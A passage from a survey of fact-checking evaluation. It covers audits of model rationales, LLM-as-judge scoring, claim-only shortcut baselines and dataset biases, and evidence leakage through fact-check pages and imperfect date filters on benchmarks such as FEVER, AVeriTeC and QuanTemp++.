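An explanation can also show that a verdict marked wrong was defensible. For the FEVER claim "Vietnam is a place", a system answered, roughly, that Vietnam is not just a place but a country, and its verdict was marked wrong. Thibault and colleagues measured how common such cases are. Two of them read the rationales of a system in which GPT-4 (GPT-3.5 for FEVER) could search the web, and marked each rationale "not wrong", "wrong" or "uncertain". For LIAR-New, a set of PolitiFact statements, they compared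 the rationales with PolitiFact's articles. FEVER has no such articles, so they checked the facts themselves.

| Dataset | Verdict marked wrong: rationale valid | Verdict marked wrong: rationale invalid | Verdict marked right: rationale valid | Verdict marked right: rationale invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIAR-New | 55 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 76 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| FEVER | 38 of 100 | 34 of 100 | not examined | not examined |
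| MM-COVID (claims about COVID-19) | 39 of 70 | 3 of 70 | 89 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

Thibault and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a reasonable lower bound on how well such systems perform but a very poor upper bound. If a system matched the LIAR-New label on 70 of every 100 claims, and these rates applied, 16 or 17 of the 30 answers that didn't match would have valid reasons, and fewer than one of the 70 that matched would have invalid reasons. About 86% of its answers would be acceptable.

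That estimate depends on how the two annotators settled their disagreements. They agreed on only 60 of the 100 LIAR-New outputs marked wrong (κ = 0.36), judging the rationale valid in 38 of those. They then discussed the other 40 and accepted 17 more. They did not discuss their disagreements about outputs marked right, so the "1 of 100" includes only the case both called wrong. One annotator alone called another five wrong, and in 16 cases one said "not wrong" and the other "uncertain".

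If a rationale counts as valid only when both annotators accepted it independently, the system in the example gives about 65 acceptable answers per 100 (0.76 × 70 + 0.38 × 30), which is below its accuracy of 70%. So accuracy is a lower bound on the share of acceptable answers only if the doubtful rationales behind verdicts scored as right also count as valid.

The agreement figure for MM-COVID is also wrong. Thibault and colleagues report 44%, but they list 39 rationales that both annotators accepted and three that both rejected, so the annotators agreed on at least 42 of 70, or 60%. The annotators agreed on 70% for FEVER.

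Some of the rationales that the annotators judged valid address a different question from the fact-checker's. In April 2022, PolitiFact rated as mostly true a claim that inflation had risen in every month of the Biden presidency. The system labeled it false, using data up to January 2024. That is a fair assessment of the claim if it is read as a 2024 statement, but a mistake for someone who wants to know whether the speaker was right in 2022. The annotators also co-wrote a paper arguing that labels are an unreliable test, and they judged the outputs marked wrong as a separate batch.

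A valid rationale also doesn't prove that the system worked from evidence. The annotators checked whether the reasoning was correct, so a rationale could pass whether GPT-4 remembered the facts or found them by searching. GPT-4 did well on these datasets without searching. Its F1 on LIAR-New was 63.6% offline and 69.7% with search, while on FEVER and MM-COVID it was about one point higher offline.

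Even with these reservations, the audit shows that many verdicts marked wrong are defensible. This matters when researchers compare language models with classifiers that output only a label, because a classifier may disagree with the same bad label but gives no reasons for an annotator to accept.

### A judge that looks for contradictions

Reading rationales by hand is slow, so Thibault and colleagues tried using GPT-4 Turbo to score them. They gave it the claim, the fact-checker's article and the system's explanation, and asked it to rate from 0 to 10 how much the article and the explanation contradict each other. They specified in the prompt that a different conclusion alone is not a contradiction, for example if the texts interpret the claim differently or consider different periods. They averaged five runs and counted a rationale as valid if its average score was 3 or less.

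The judge agreed with the human labels on 68% of the LIAR-New rationales. Thibault and colleagues point out that this is higher than the 60% agreement between the two annotators, but the comparison is unfair because the annotators chose among three answers, while the judge's test left out the cases they had marked "uncertain". That appears to leave 85 rationales, of which 55 are valid, so a judge that always answered "valid" would agree with 65% of the labels, only about three fewer than the real judge. Thibault and colleagues also chose the cut-off of 3 because it fitted these labels best, so 68% is probably optimistic.

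With two other versions of the prompt, the judge agreed with 68% of the labels when it had to answer yes or no, and 67% when it could also answer "unsure", which it never did. Thibault and colleagues do not recommend this as a main measure, partly because a good explanation has to do more than avoid contradictions. An explanation that says almost nothing would get a perfect score.

### Why a convincing explanation may not be the real reason

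The measures so far test whether an explanation is plausible or close to a reference. A faithful explanation, by contrast, describes what actually led the system to its verdict.

Some systems write the explanation after choosing the verdict, so the explanation can't have influenced the verdict, even if it cites the right evidence and matches the reference. In the baseline for the 2026 competition, one call to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash predicts the verdict from the evidence, and another then writes a justification for it. In the 2025 competition, a team called EFC assigned some "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence" verdicts using only the cosine similarity of the retrieved passages, to save calls to a language model. Any written explanation for those verdicts would have to be added afterwards.

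Other systems write their reasoning before the verdict, so the reasoning can affect it, but convincing reasoning is only weak evidence that it did. A model that can argue both sides of a claim, as in the system by Kumar and colleagues, can also argue well for a verdict it reached in some other way.

The deletion test that Wang and colleagues used to build LonsRex in 2026 comes closer to measuring how much each step of a rationale influences the verdict. Most steps barely changed the verdict's probability when deleted, so many that a reader would take for reasons had little effect. But the test measures a rationale's effect on a model that reads it, which may not be the model that wrote it.

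Cited sources may also have little to do with the answer. Some teams in the 2024 competition had a language model generate an answer and then searched for a document to support it. The organisers checked 20 answers from each of the top four teams, choosing only answers that an automatic test had failed to match with their documents. The documents supported all 20 answers from the winning team, but only 12 of the 20 from Dunamu-ml, the team with the best evidence score. Checking only suspicious cases exaggerates the problem, but the evidence score did not detect it because it compares answers with the reference without checking the cited page. Models can also produce evidence from memory, and *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses AVeriTeC's matching method to flag claims for which they do.

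Researchers can test faithfulness directly by changing the model's stated reason and checking whether the verdict changes accordingly. Suppose a model writes that Nicklaus won six Masters titles, so a claim of five is false. A researcher can change "six" to "five" in the rationale and let the model continue from there. If it still answers "false", the verdict did not depend on the number in the rationale. The model may have remembered the correct number or reacted to the wording of the claim. The evidence and justification scores in the three competitions do not include such a test.

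## Can a model score well without verifying the claim?

In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested how well a model could do without evidence on FEVER, whose claims annotators wrote from Wikipedia. They trained BERT, a small language model, to predict the verdict from the claim alone. It was right on 61.7% of the development claims, compared with 33.3% for guessing among the three equally common labels. NSMN, the leading system that used the evidence, scored only 8 points higher.

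BERT was using shortcuts, features that predict the label in one dataset but have no bearing on whether the claim is true. To find them, Schuster and colleagues scored every pair of neighbouring words w against every label l:

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) × log(p(l | w) / p(l))

The fraction compares how common the label is among claims containing the phrase with how common it is overall. The factor p(w, l), the frequency of phrase and label together, keeps phrases that occur only once or twice from topping the list. These are some of the highest-scoring phrases for "refuted":

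| Phrase | Share refuted, training claims | Share refuted, development claims |
|---|---|---|
| did not | 83% | 90% |
| yet to | 90% | 96% |
| refused to | 87% | 97% |
| failed to | 88% | 96% |
| unable to | 88% | 95% |

FEVER's interface warned annotators about the word "not", but phrases without it predicted a claim's label just as well. General knowledge seems to matter less than wording. Another claim-only classifier scored 57.3% with word vectors that carry some general knowledge and 54.1% with random ones.

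### Evidence that reverses the verdict

A high claim-only score shows that the wording gives verdicts away, but a model that also sees the evidence might still ignore the wording. To test this, Schuster and colleagues took 239 FEVER pairs and wrote a contrary claim and contrary evidence for each. One group looks like this:

| Claim | Evidence: Magic Johnson played for the Lakers for 13 seasons | Evidence: he played for the Giants and no other team |
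|---|---|---|
| Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers | Refuted | Supported |
| Magic Johnson played for the Lakers | Supported | Refuted |

Every claim in the resulting 956 pairs is supported once and refuted once, so a program that ignores the evidence gets exactly half of the pairs right. NSMN's accuracy fell from 81.8% on FEVER's supported and refuted claims to 58.7% on the generated pairs, and BERT's fell from 86.2% to 58.3%.

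The models made some use of the evidence. The published scores leave out the original pairs, which Schuster and colleagues chose because NSMN judged them correctly. If the scores cover the other three pairs in each group, a program that ignored the evidence and got every original right would score only 33%. Adding the originals back would raise NSMN's score to 69%, still 13 points below its FEVER score. Some of the remaining loss may come from memorized facts rather than phrases, because a model that has learned where Magic Johnson played may disregard evidence that he played for the Giants.

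Several groups have tried to train models not to rely on give-away phrases, which has usually lowered accuracy on FEVER. Schuster and colleagues gave extra weight in training to claims that contain such a phrase but don't have the label it usually goes with. This raised BERT's score on the generated pairs to 61.6% and lowered its FEVER score to 84.6%.

Thorne and Vlachos (2020), in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, trained BERT further on about 700 symmetric pairs. Its accuracy on other symmetric pairs rose from 74.8% to 87.1%, but its FEVER accuracy fell from 86.9% to 78.8%. When they penalised changes to the parameters that mattered most for FEVER, accuracy was 85.1% on the symmetric pairs and 82.2% on FEVER. The symmetric pairs contain no "not enough evidence" examples, so the model partly forgets that label, and this part of the FEVER loss is unrelated to shortcuts.

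Another method, product of experts, multiplies the model's label probabilities by those of a claim-only model during training, so the main model gains little from learning to predict labels from the claim alone. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) lists a result in which this method raised BERT's score on the symmetric test from 56.5% to 66.3% and lowered its FEVER score by 1.5 points. BERT's baseline score varies by almost 20 points between these papers, so only the changes within each paper are comparable.

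### Claim-only scores on other datasets

Thorne and Vlachos also trained RoBERTa on three datasets, with and without the text that accompanies each claim. LIAR-Plus adds a passage to each PolitiFact statement in LIAR.

| Dataset | Accuracy, claim only | Accuracy, claim and second text |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 61.5% | 88.9% |
| FEVER, supported and refuted only | 79.1% | 92.2% |
| MultiFC | 46.0% | 44.8% |
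| LIAR-Plus | 28.7% | 20.5% |
| LIAR-Plus, true and false only | 72.6% | 70.5% |

Adding the evidence improved scores only on FEVER. On the other datasets, a good score doesn't show that a model used the evidence. Thorne and Vlachos attribute the cues in FEVER to its annotators' habits, and those in LIAR and MultiFC to the political viewpoints reflected in real claims. The model given both the claim and the evidence may have failed to learn the LIAR task, since its 20.5% is about what a model would score by always choosing the most common rating.

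Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) ran a much simpler claim-only baseline in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* The baseline counts how often each word appears in a claim, gives rare words more weight, and fits a logistic regression, which adds up a learned weight for each word. The table compares its macro-F1 with that of random guessing and of SANCTUARY, an evidence-retrieving system that was runner-up in the second AVeriTeC competition.

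| Dataset | Random guess | Claim only | SANCTUARY |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | 23.3 | 37.1 | 48.2 |
| SciFact | 33.2 | 39.6 | 70.0 |
| ClimateCheck (social media posts about climate) | 32.8 | 59.5 | 31.5 |
| ClimateFEVER (climate claims checked against Wikipedia) | 21.8 | 36.8 | 38.9 |

On ClimateFEVER the word counter comes within about two points of a full retrieval system, and on ClimateCheck it is far ahead. The ClimateCheck gap is probably smaller than it looks, because SANCTUARY's scores for the three separate labels average 51, but the word counter leads on either figure.

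A classifier given only the claim can also score well on one measure and poorly on another. On AVeriTeC, one such classifier had an accuracy of 55.2%, below the roughly 60% that always answering "refuted" would score.

*Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) also found that claim-only models scored well above random guessing on SciFact, where an expert wrote the negations and avoided obvious negation words. Usmanova and colleagues' scores by label suggest that negation is not the main cue there. Their classifier had an F1 of 0.63 on "not enough information" but only 0.19 on "refuted", where random guessing scored 0.31.

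Usmanova and colleagues prompted Claude Opus 4.8 with 63 AVeriTeC claims and no evidence, and it labeled 81.0% correctly. With the human annotators' evidence, it labeled 87.3% correctly, a difference of four claims. They had not tuned the model on AVeriTeC, so the claim-only score mostly reflects what it already knew or found plausible. Telling memory from plausibility requires other tests, such as masking the names in a claim.

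Claims written by language models contain their own words that give away the label. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) examined inference data, in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. Classifiers that saw only the second sentence did well on data written by language models, where a second sentence starting with "There" was more likely to follow from the first. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences also did much better on other models' sentences than on human ones, so different models may leave similar traces. Verifiers tuned on synthetic claims therefore risk learning these traces. *MiniCheck* reduces this risk by giving the same claim both labels.

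### Topics and dates

The topics in a dataset can also reveal its verdicts. Thibault and colleagues tested for this with a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. Its only input was whether each claim contained any of the dataset's 40 most frequent words, excluding common function words. Another forest used only the date, or the first three digits of a tweet's ID number, which depend on when the user posted it.

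The table lists every dataset that failed either test, with the forest's macro-F1. Random guessing gives about 50, and a dash means no score.

| Dataset | 40 words | Date |
|---|---|---|
| *Claims* | | |
| IFND | 82.2 | – |
| MM-COVID | 77.1 | – |
| TruthSeeker2023 | 66.8 | – |
| Twitter16 | 66.4 | 95.9 |
| Twitter15 | 62.2 | 85.6 |
| CoAID | 60.9 | 48.3 |
| FibVID | 53.3 | 62.2 |
| X-Fact | 45.8 | 61.5 |
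| Rumors | 45.6 | 74.2 |
| ClaimsKG | 44.0 | 62.3 |
| MediaEval | – | 72.2 |
| *Longer texts* | | |
| BanFakeNews | 91.8 | 98.3 |
| ISOT Fake News | 91.8 | 87.7 |
| TI-CNN | 89.1 | 78.1 |
| BenjaminPoliticalNews | 72.2 | – |
| Celebrity | 64.0 | – |
| CT-FAN | 62.2 | – |

In TruthSeeker2023, a collection of tweets, some words predict whether a tweet is true. About half of the tweets are true, but of the 10,664 that contain "Biden", only 44 are, and none of the 2,584 that contain "Harris" are. Tweets with "Trump" are more mixed, at 63% true. Words such as "vaccines" and "pfizer" consistently go with false tweets, and "marijuana" and "wealth" with true ones. A model trained on this data could learn to call any statement about Joe Biden false, which would raise its score on the dataset's own test claims.

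Dates predict verdicts when researchers collect true and false claims at different times, or when one news event supplies most of the claims with a given label. On Twitter16, the extreme case, the date alone gave a score of 95.9, while GPT-4, without training on the dataset, scored 55.8 from the text and 49.2 with web search. A tuned model that beats GPT-4 on Twitter16 may therefore have learned which events the false rumours were about. A similar pattern probably also explains the near-perfect scores on FinGuard's financial news.

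A dataset can pass the keyword test and still contain give-away phrases, as FEVER did with a macro-F1 of 41.3. Always answering "true" on FEVER's true and false claims would give the same score, so the forest probably learned only which label is more common. The test is badly suited to finding phrases like "did not" or "yet to" because it looks at single words and removes function words, which normally include "did" and "not". A classifier trained on the whole claim finds these phrases easily.

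### The style of a news outlet

Some large datasets label articles by publisher, since checking a million articles by hand is impractical. NELA-GT-2019 contains 1.12 million articles from 260 news sources and gives each article its source's reliability rating. In *Explainable Misinformation Detection from Text*, Bašić, Fuckner and Wiggers (2022) trained two models on samples of it with equal numbers of reliable and unreliable articles. In one version, the training and test articles came from the same outlets, while in the other, no outlet appeared in both sets.

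| Model | Accuracy, shared outlets | Accuracy, unseen outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on words and short phrases | 83.8% | 74.5% |
| DistilBERT, a small language model | 91.3% | 75.4% |

The language model's lead shrank from 7.5 points to less than one, so most of its advantage came from recognising the outlets. The logistic regression's 50 most important features include clues to the outlet, such as "tass" (the Russian news agency, in third place), "ap", "natural news" and "breitbart", as well as stock phrases like "read more". Because the labels describe the outlet rather than the article, a model can score well by recognising the outlet. Even the 75% on unseen outlets may come partly from topics or writing styles that unreliable outlets share.

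Popular tools for explaining models can miss such shortcuts. Bašić and colleagues applied SHAP, which estimates how much each word contributes to a prediction, to the logistic regression, whose actual weights they could inspect. They identified ten outlet names and related phrases among the model's 50 top-weighted features. Only one of these, "tass", appeared in SHAP's top 50, in 30th place, while many of the other places went to words like "in" and "it". Testing the model on outlets absent from its training data is a more reliable check.

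### Matching passages in grounded verification

In grounded verification, the model always has a document, but it may do little more than look for a passage that resembles the claim. Rao and Callison-Burch read 1,000 of the reasoning traces that GPT-4o-mini wrote for LLM-AggreFact's examples and sorted them into six patterns. The table illustrates these patterns with the report on the mayor's bus lane, where journey times fell by 20% at rush hour and by 4% over the whole day.

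| Pattern | Example of a claim |
|---|---|
| Finding a passage that states or contradicts the claim | Rush-hour journeys became 20% faster. |
| Drawing out what the document implies | The lane has helped commuters. |
| Noticing that the document lacks the information | The lane is red. |
| Combining several passages | The improvement was greater at rush hour than over the whole day. |
| Spotting a claim that is broader or narrower than the document | Bus lanes make journeys faster. |
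| Checking a procedure or sequence step by step | The authority painted the lane, put up signs and then opened it. |

The first pattern dominates the 24,100 retained traces. Step-by-step checking is most common in RAGTruth, where it appears in only about 0.9% of traces. Missing information is the reason for more than 70% of verdicts in FactCheck-GPT but under 1% in AggreFact-CNN. Part of that difference comes from the labels, since only unsupported claims can fail for lack of information, and 76% of FactCheck-GPT's test claims are unsupported, compared with 10% of AggreFact-CNN's.

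The general result is plausible, but the figures behind it are unreliable. They leave out the 21% of examples on which GPT-4o-mini's verdict differed from the label, which probably include many of the harder ones. Rao and Callison-Burch also report 27,988 instances of the matching pattern, more than the number of traces. Allowing several patterns per trace would not explain this, because each trace could still count only once for matching. The figure may include several passages per trace, or the examples they meant to leave out. Either way, it can't be converted into a share of the benchmark.

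The paper's showcase example also has a flaw. A small verifier trained on the traces reaches the right verdict on the boiling-point claim that MiniCheck got wrong, but it writes that 100°C is equivalent to 100°F and, a sentence later, that it equals 212°F. This problem also affects the main result, since a trace records what GPT-4o-mini wrote, which may not be how it reached its verdict.

Rao and Callison-Burch used this small verifier, which has one billion parameters, to study errors in different fields.

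- On LLM-AggreFact, its most common mistake was to accept a claim because it shared words with the document (5.3% of all examples). Next came failing to combine information from several sentences (4.6%).
- On SciFact, 41.4% of its errors came from excessive caution. It rejected a claim about what the 1,000 Genomes Project makes possible because the abstract didn't mention the number of genomes. Confusion about negation or time caused another 32.8%.
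- On claims made from school mathematics problems, 43.2% of its errors were in arithmetic, 25.0% came from excessive caution and 22.7% from failing to combine information.

The first percentages are shares of all examples and the others are shares of errors, so they aren't comparable. The verifier was trained only on LLM-AggreFact traces, and its weakness in arithmetic may come from that training and its small size. A larger model might make quite different mistakes.

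Other work also suggests that matching hides weaknesses. *Assessing the Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (Dougrez-Lewis, Akhter et al., 2025) separates claims that follow from their evidence by deduction from those that need abduction, or inferring the most likely explanation. Three leading commercial models coped with the deductive claims but consistently failed on the abductive ones, and asking for a written rationale did not always help. A benchmark in which a single passage settles most claims would not reveal this weakness.

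### Baselines that expose each shortcut

All of these checks are cheap compared with tuning a large model.

| Possible shortcut | Baseline | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Give-away phrases | A classifier trained on the claims alone | It clearly beats always giving the most common label |
| Names and topics | A random forest on the most frequent words | Macro-F1 well above random guessing |
| Time of collection | A classifier that sees only the date | Macro-F1 well above random guessing |
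| Style of the publisher | The same model, tested on publishers absent from its training data | A large fall in accuracy |
| Shared words | A rule that answers "supported" if the document contains most of the claim's words | It comes close to the verifier |
| Length or type of document | A classifier that sees only the document | It clearly beats always giving the most common label |

Rao and Callison-Burch report no word-overlap rule of this kind, although it would measure directly how far matching alone can get on LLM-AggreFact.

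The claims that a baseline gets wrong are more useful for measuring verification than the difference between its score and the verifier's. That difference is not the amount of real verification, because both may be right about the same claim for different reasons. On FEVER, RoBERTa missed 38.5% of the claims without evidence and 11.1% with it. Even if all the mistakes it made with evidence were on claims it had also missed without it, RoBERTa must have got at least 71% of those claims right once it could read the evidence. The results on MultiFC and LIAR-Plus do not guarantee a similar minimum.

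## Does the supplied evidence give the verdict away?

Supplied evidence can already contain the answer, so a model may not have to check the claim at all. This is called evidence leakage. A page may repeat a fact-checker's ruling, or it may contain information that nobody had when the claim was made. These problems often occur together, since most fact-checks appear after the claim, but each can also occur alone.

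| Page | Repeats a ruling | Later than the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The transport authority's report, February | No | No |
| A fact-check of a councillor's identical claim, February | Yes | No |
| A fact-check of the mayor's claim, April | Yes | Yes |
| The authority's corrected figures, June | No | Yes |

Blocking fact-checking sites would leave the June figures in the evidence, while a date limit would leave the fact-check of the councillor.

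### Refuting a claim that nobody has checked

Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022), in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, argue that leaked rulings hide the hardest part of fact-checking. One example is the rumour that manufacturers might kill 500,000 sharks to produce the COVID-19 vaccine. Reliable sources would probably report this if it were true, but because it is false, nobody had a reason to write that vaccine makers would not kill sharks. No page on the web contradicted the claim until fact-checkers refuted it. They did so by finding the assumption behind it, that the vaccines used squalene harvested from sharks, and showing that the assumption was wrong.

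To see how common this is, they read the fact-checks of 100 false or misleading claims from PolitiFact and Snopes. They set aside 25 that involved things like manipulated images or scam web pages. In 20 of the other 75 cases, the fact-checkers had found evidence that contradicted the claim, such as official statistics. In 49 cases, the fact-checkers had to identify the claimant's source and show that it didn't support the claim or wasn't credible. One such claim was that 90% of rural women in Morocco are illiterate. No comparable statistics existed, and the fact-checkers traced the figure to a ten-year-old document from the US aid agency.

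A system given only a claim and a collection of documents can look for contradicting statistics, but it has no good way to tell which document the claimant relied on. The sample is small and comes from two American sites, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

Existing fact-checks are still useful evidence for claims that people repeat. FACT-GPT, for example, matches new posts with claims that fact-checkers have already debunked. But a high score on that task doesn't show that a system could refute a new rumour.

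### How much evidence repeats a ruling

Glockner and colleagues searched MultiFC's evidence, which came from Google results, for addresses of fact-checking sites and phrases that discuss whether a claim is true. The search flagged 69.7% of the 16,244 claims they identified as misinformation. They then checked 100 flagged and 100 unflagged claims by hand, and found leaked evidence for 97 of the flagged claims and 32 of the unflagged ones. These figures imply that about 77% of the misinformation claims had leaked evidence. Only five of the unflagged claims they checked had refuting evidence and no leak.

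Glockner and colleagues also trained BERT to predict PolitiFact's ratings from the MultiFC snippets. Given only the snippets, it correctly rated 59.2% of the claims with detected leaks and 23.0% of the others. When the input also included the claim, these figures were 59.3% and 25.9%, so on the leaked claims the model did about as well without the claim. The two groups of claims have different mixes of ratings, which could account for part of the gap, but leakage also had an effect when they tested the same claims with leaked and with unleaked evidence.

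*Complex Claim Verification with Evidence Retrieved in the Wild* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on a full system that searches the web, summarises what it finds and chooses one of PolitiFact's six ratings. The table gives the system's accuracy on two sets of 200 claims.

| Restriction on the search | Development claims | Test claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 49.0% |
| No fact-checking sites | 37.5% | 33.5% |
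| Only pages from before the claim | 42.5% | 33.5% |

With either restriction, the system judged 31 fewer test claims correctly. The matching losses would make sense if much of the system's success came from fact-checks of the same claims it was checking, because both restrictions remove those.

### Filters and what gets through them

The usual filter blocks a list of fact-checking sites, but it misses other sites that repeat a ruling. For a claim that San Francisco's ban on plastic bags had sent more people to hospital, Chen and colleagues' search returned a newspaper article from six weeks later that contained PolitiFact's rating, "Mostly False". Glockner and colleagues found a ruling that had spread to Pinterest.

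AVeriTeC excluded the fact-checking article and pages published after the claim as evidence. Schlichtkrull and colleagues estimate that about 6% of the answers in the development set still come from fact-checking sites, mainly because another organisation had already checked the same claim. They call their protection against later evidence approximate. When annotators couldn't find a claim's date, they used the date of the fact-check, which could be days later, and Google sometimes misdates pages.

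Newer work filters evidence in other ways. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) describes a Japanese benchmark that accepts evidence only from 1,397 approved domains, such as those of government bodies, universities and listed companies, and leaves out two fact-checking sites. An approved site can still report a fact-checker's ruling. *RAEGNet* (2026), a system for detecting fake news in text and images, removes fact-checking pages and text that states a verdict on the claim with words such as "false" or "debunked". It then uses a language model to look for implied verdicts.

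*Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) uses the fact-checking article itself as evidence, after GPT-4o-mini has deleted every sentence that states or strongly implies the verdict. This should stop a model from copying the ruling, but the remaining text still contains the facts the journalist selected as relevant, including any found by tracing the source of the claim. For the shark claim, the article would still explain where the squalene story came from. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can draw a conclusion from a finished investigation.

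Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Credible, Unreliable or Leaked?*, trained a classifier to recognise text from fact-checking articles. It correctly classified 89.0% of full articles and 79.5% of headlines in a test split equally among three classes (credible, unreliable and fact-checked). They then applied it to the evidence in existing datasets.

| Dataset | Type of evidence | Classified as fact-checks |
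|---|---|---|
| LIAR-PLUS | Passages from PolitiFact's rulings | 98.5% |
| MOCHEG | Extracts from fact-checking articles | 83.6% |
| VERITE | Headlines found by searching for image captions | 35.3% |
| NewsCLIPpings+ | Headlines found by searching for images | 14.1% |

The first two results mainly confirm that the classifier works, since the evidence in those datasets is known to come from fact-checks. The last is hard to interpret because the classifier gets a fifth of headlines wrong, so it would flag some even in a collection without fact-checks. The classifier also recognises where a text comes from, not whether it contains a verdict. For example, it flagged the Snopes headline "Does This NASA Photo Show a 'Portal' and 'Wall' on Mars?", which doesn't give the answer. Chrysidis and colleagues did not test how much filtering would lower the scores of fact-checking systems.

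When a model searches the live web, researchers can also count how often it cites the original fact-check. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) includes this count for PolitiFact's articles.

### Search queries that depend on the answer

Even if no page contains a ruling, the ruling can influence which pages the search finds. To build QuanTemp++, V and colleagues again blocked fact-checking sites and limited the search to pages from before the claim. But a language model wrote the search queries after reading the fact-checkers' justifications. The example in its prompt is a claim that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, broke election rules by speaking in Howrah on 6 April. One of the queries asks about the "silence period", the 48 hours before voting in which campaigning is banned. The claim doesn't mention this period, but the justification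 does, explaining that Howrah didn't vote until 10 April.

V and colleagues point out that a system facing a new claim couldn't use such queries. They trained a small model to write queries from the claim alone. Its queries found 31% of the relevant evidence in the top ten results, compared with 32% for searching with the claim itself and 54% for the original queries. The comparison somewhat favours the original queries, because V and colleagues used them to decide which evidence counted as relevant.

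A model can also have memorized the answer. In query expansion, a language model writes a passage that might verify the claim, and the system searches for real documents that resemble it. The passage doesn't have to be accurate, and the method is supposed to work even when the model has never seen the evidence. *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?* tested this assumption with seven language models. Depending on the model and method, 37% to 68% of the passages written for AVeriTeC claims contained a sentence that followed from the human annotators' evidence. On FEVER, whose evidence comes from Wikipedia, the range was 69% to 84%.

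The table shows results on AVeriTeC when GPT-4o-mini wrote the passages for one of these methods. The evidence score measures word overlap with the annotators' evidence.

| Search | Claims | Evidence score | Macro-F1 of the verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | All | 17.8 | 32.0 |
| Claim and passage | All | 19.1 | 32.6 |
| Claim and passage | Passage contains known evidence | 21.6 | 38.3 |
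| Claim and passage | Passage does not | 17.4 | 27.6 |

On average, the passages helped only when the model already knew some of the evidence, which suggests that the method would be less useful for new claims. But the comparison is flawed because the first row covers all claims, while the last covers only those whose evidence the model didn't know, which are probably more obscure and harder to search for. A fair test would run the claim-only search on the claims in the last row. He and colleagues add that the study covers only systems with a fixed sequence of steps and benchmarks that are never updated.

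Search engines may also introduce hindsight. In an example from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a search for "October 7" limited to pages from before 2022 returned many articles about conflict in the Middle East, while a search for "June 18" with the same limit returned ordinary pages about the date. Even if every page about the Middle East was published before 2022, the ranking seems to reflect the Hamas attack of October 2023.

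### How reliable date limits are

The date limit also lets later information through. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested Google's "before:" filter on 393 forecasting questions whose answers are now known, retrieving about 100 pages for each. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the cut-off date, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer directly. The pages were judged by a language model, whose ratings matched human ratings on 76% of a sample of 134.

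Some pages had been updated since they were first published. One tracker of missile launches dated from 2017 but listed launches up to 2023. Others were old articles with links to recent news beside the text, or pages that displayed the wrong date. Pages that gave strong hints or the answer made a model's forecasts much more accurate. On 93 questions for which a page had revealed the answer, the model's average squared error fell from 0.24 to 0.11. Always answering 50% would score 0.25.

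These were forecasting questions, and a fact-checking system that reads only five pages per claim would encounter fewer leaks than one that reads 100. But AVeriTeC and QuanTemp++ used the same kind of date limit. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) found a similar problem with questions settled after the models' training data ended, so memory couldn't explain it. With date-limited search, 17% to 19% of the reasoning behind the forecasts, weighted by its influence on them, relied on information from after the cut-off. The share fell to 3% to 4% when a program also checked the date of each statement and discarded late ones.

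### Dating AVeriTeC's evidence

Lu and Setiawan, who also tested the model's memory by masking names in the claims, measured how much scores on AVeriTeC rise with later evidence. The dataset doesn't record when the evidence pages were published, so they tried to recover the dates for 5,565 answers to questions about supported and refuted claims. They checked the live page first, then an Internet Archive copy if necessary.

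| Best available date | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In the page's address, such as /2020/10/30/ | 533 | 9.6% |
| Publication date in the page's code | 1,603 | 28.8% |
| Another date in the page's code | 96 | 1.7% |
| Date of the archived copy only | 2,252 | 40.5% |
| None | 1,081 | 19.4% |

They trusted the first three kinds of date, which covered 2,232 answers. Of these, 419 (18.8%) came from pages published after the claim. The date of an archived copy shows only that the page existed by then. If the copy is older than the claim, the page must be too, but a newer copy doesn't show which came first. Newer copies are common because Schlichtkrull and colleagues archived the evidence pages themselves.

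Lu and Setiawan then gave Qwen3-14B, without further training, up to five answers per claim and asked whether the claim was supported or refuted. In one condition it had access to all the evidence, and in the other only to evidence known to predate the claim. Without evidence, its accuracy was 75.3%.

| Claims | Number | Earlier evidence only | All evidence | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
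| With evidence known to be earlier | 1,152 | 82.4% | 85.5% | 3.1 |
| Without such evidence | 1,361 | 74.6% | 83.5% | 9.0 |
| All | 2,513 | 78.2% | 84.4% | 6.3 |

Strict hindsight contributes about 1.4 of the 6.3 points gained, not 3.1 as Lu and Setiawan describe. The 3.1 points are an average over 1,152 claims, or 46% of the total, so these claims add 0.46 × 3.1 = 1.4 points to the overall gain.

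The other 4.9 points come from claims for which the model had no evidence in the restricted condition. Some of the excluded evidence was later than the claim and some was only undated, so the experiment can't show how much of this gain is hindsight. The same uncertainty applies to the 1.4 points, because undated evidence was excluded there too.

Most of the excluded evidence had no reliable date. Of the answers that the model saw in the other condition, the restriction removed 68%, but only 7.7% were reliably dated after the claim. Nearly nine tenths of the removed answers may therefore have been available when the claim was made. Removing the same number of answers at random would show how much accuracy the model loses from having less to read. The experiment shows that AVeriTeC contains later evidence, but it gives no firm estimate of how much this evidence inflates scores.

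### Why QuanTemp++ showed no effect

On QuanTemp++, accuracy differed by only 0.05 points between the two conditions. Lu and Setiawan attribute this to the date restriction having little to remove. About 91% of the answers the model saw would also have passed the restriction, and for 70% of the claims the evidence was identical in both conditions.

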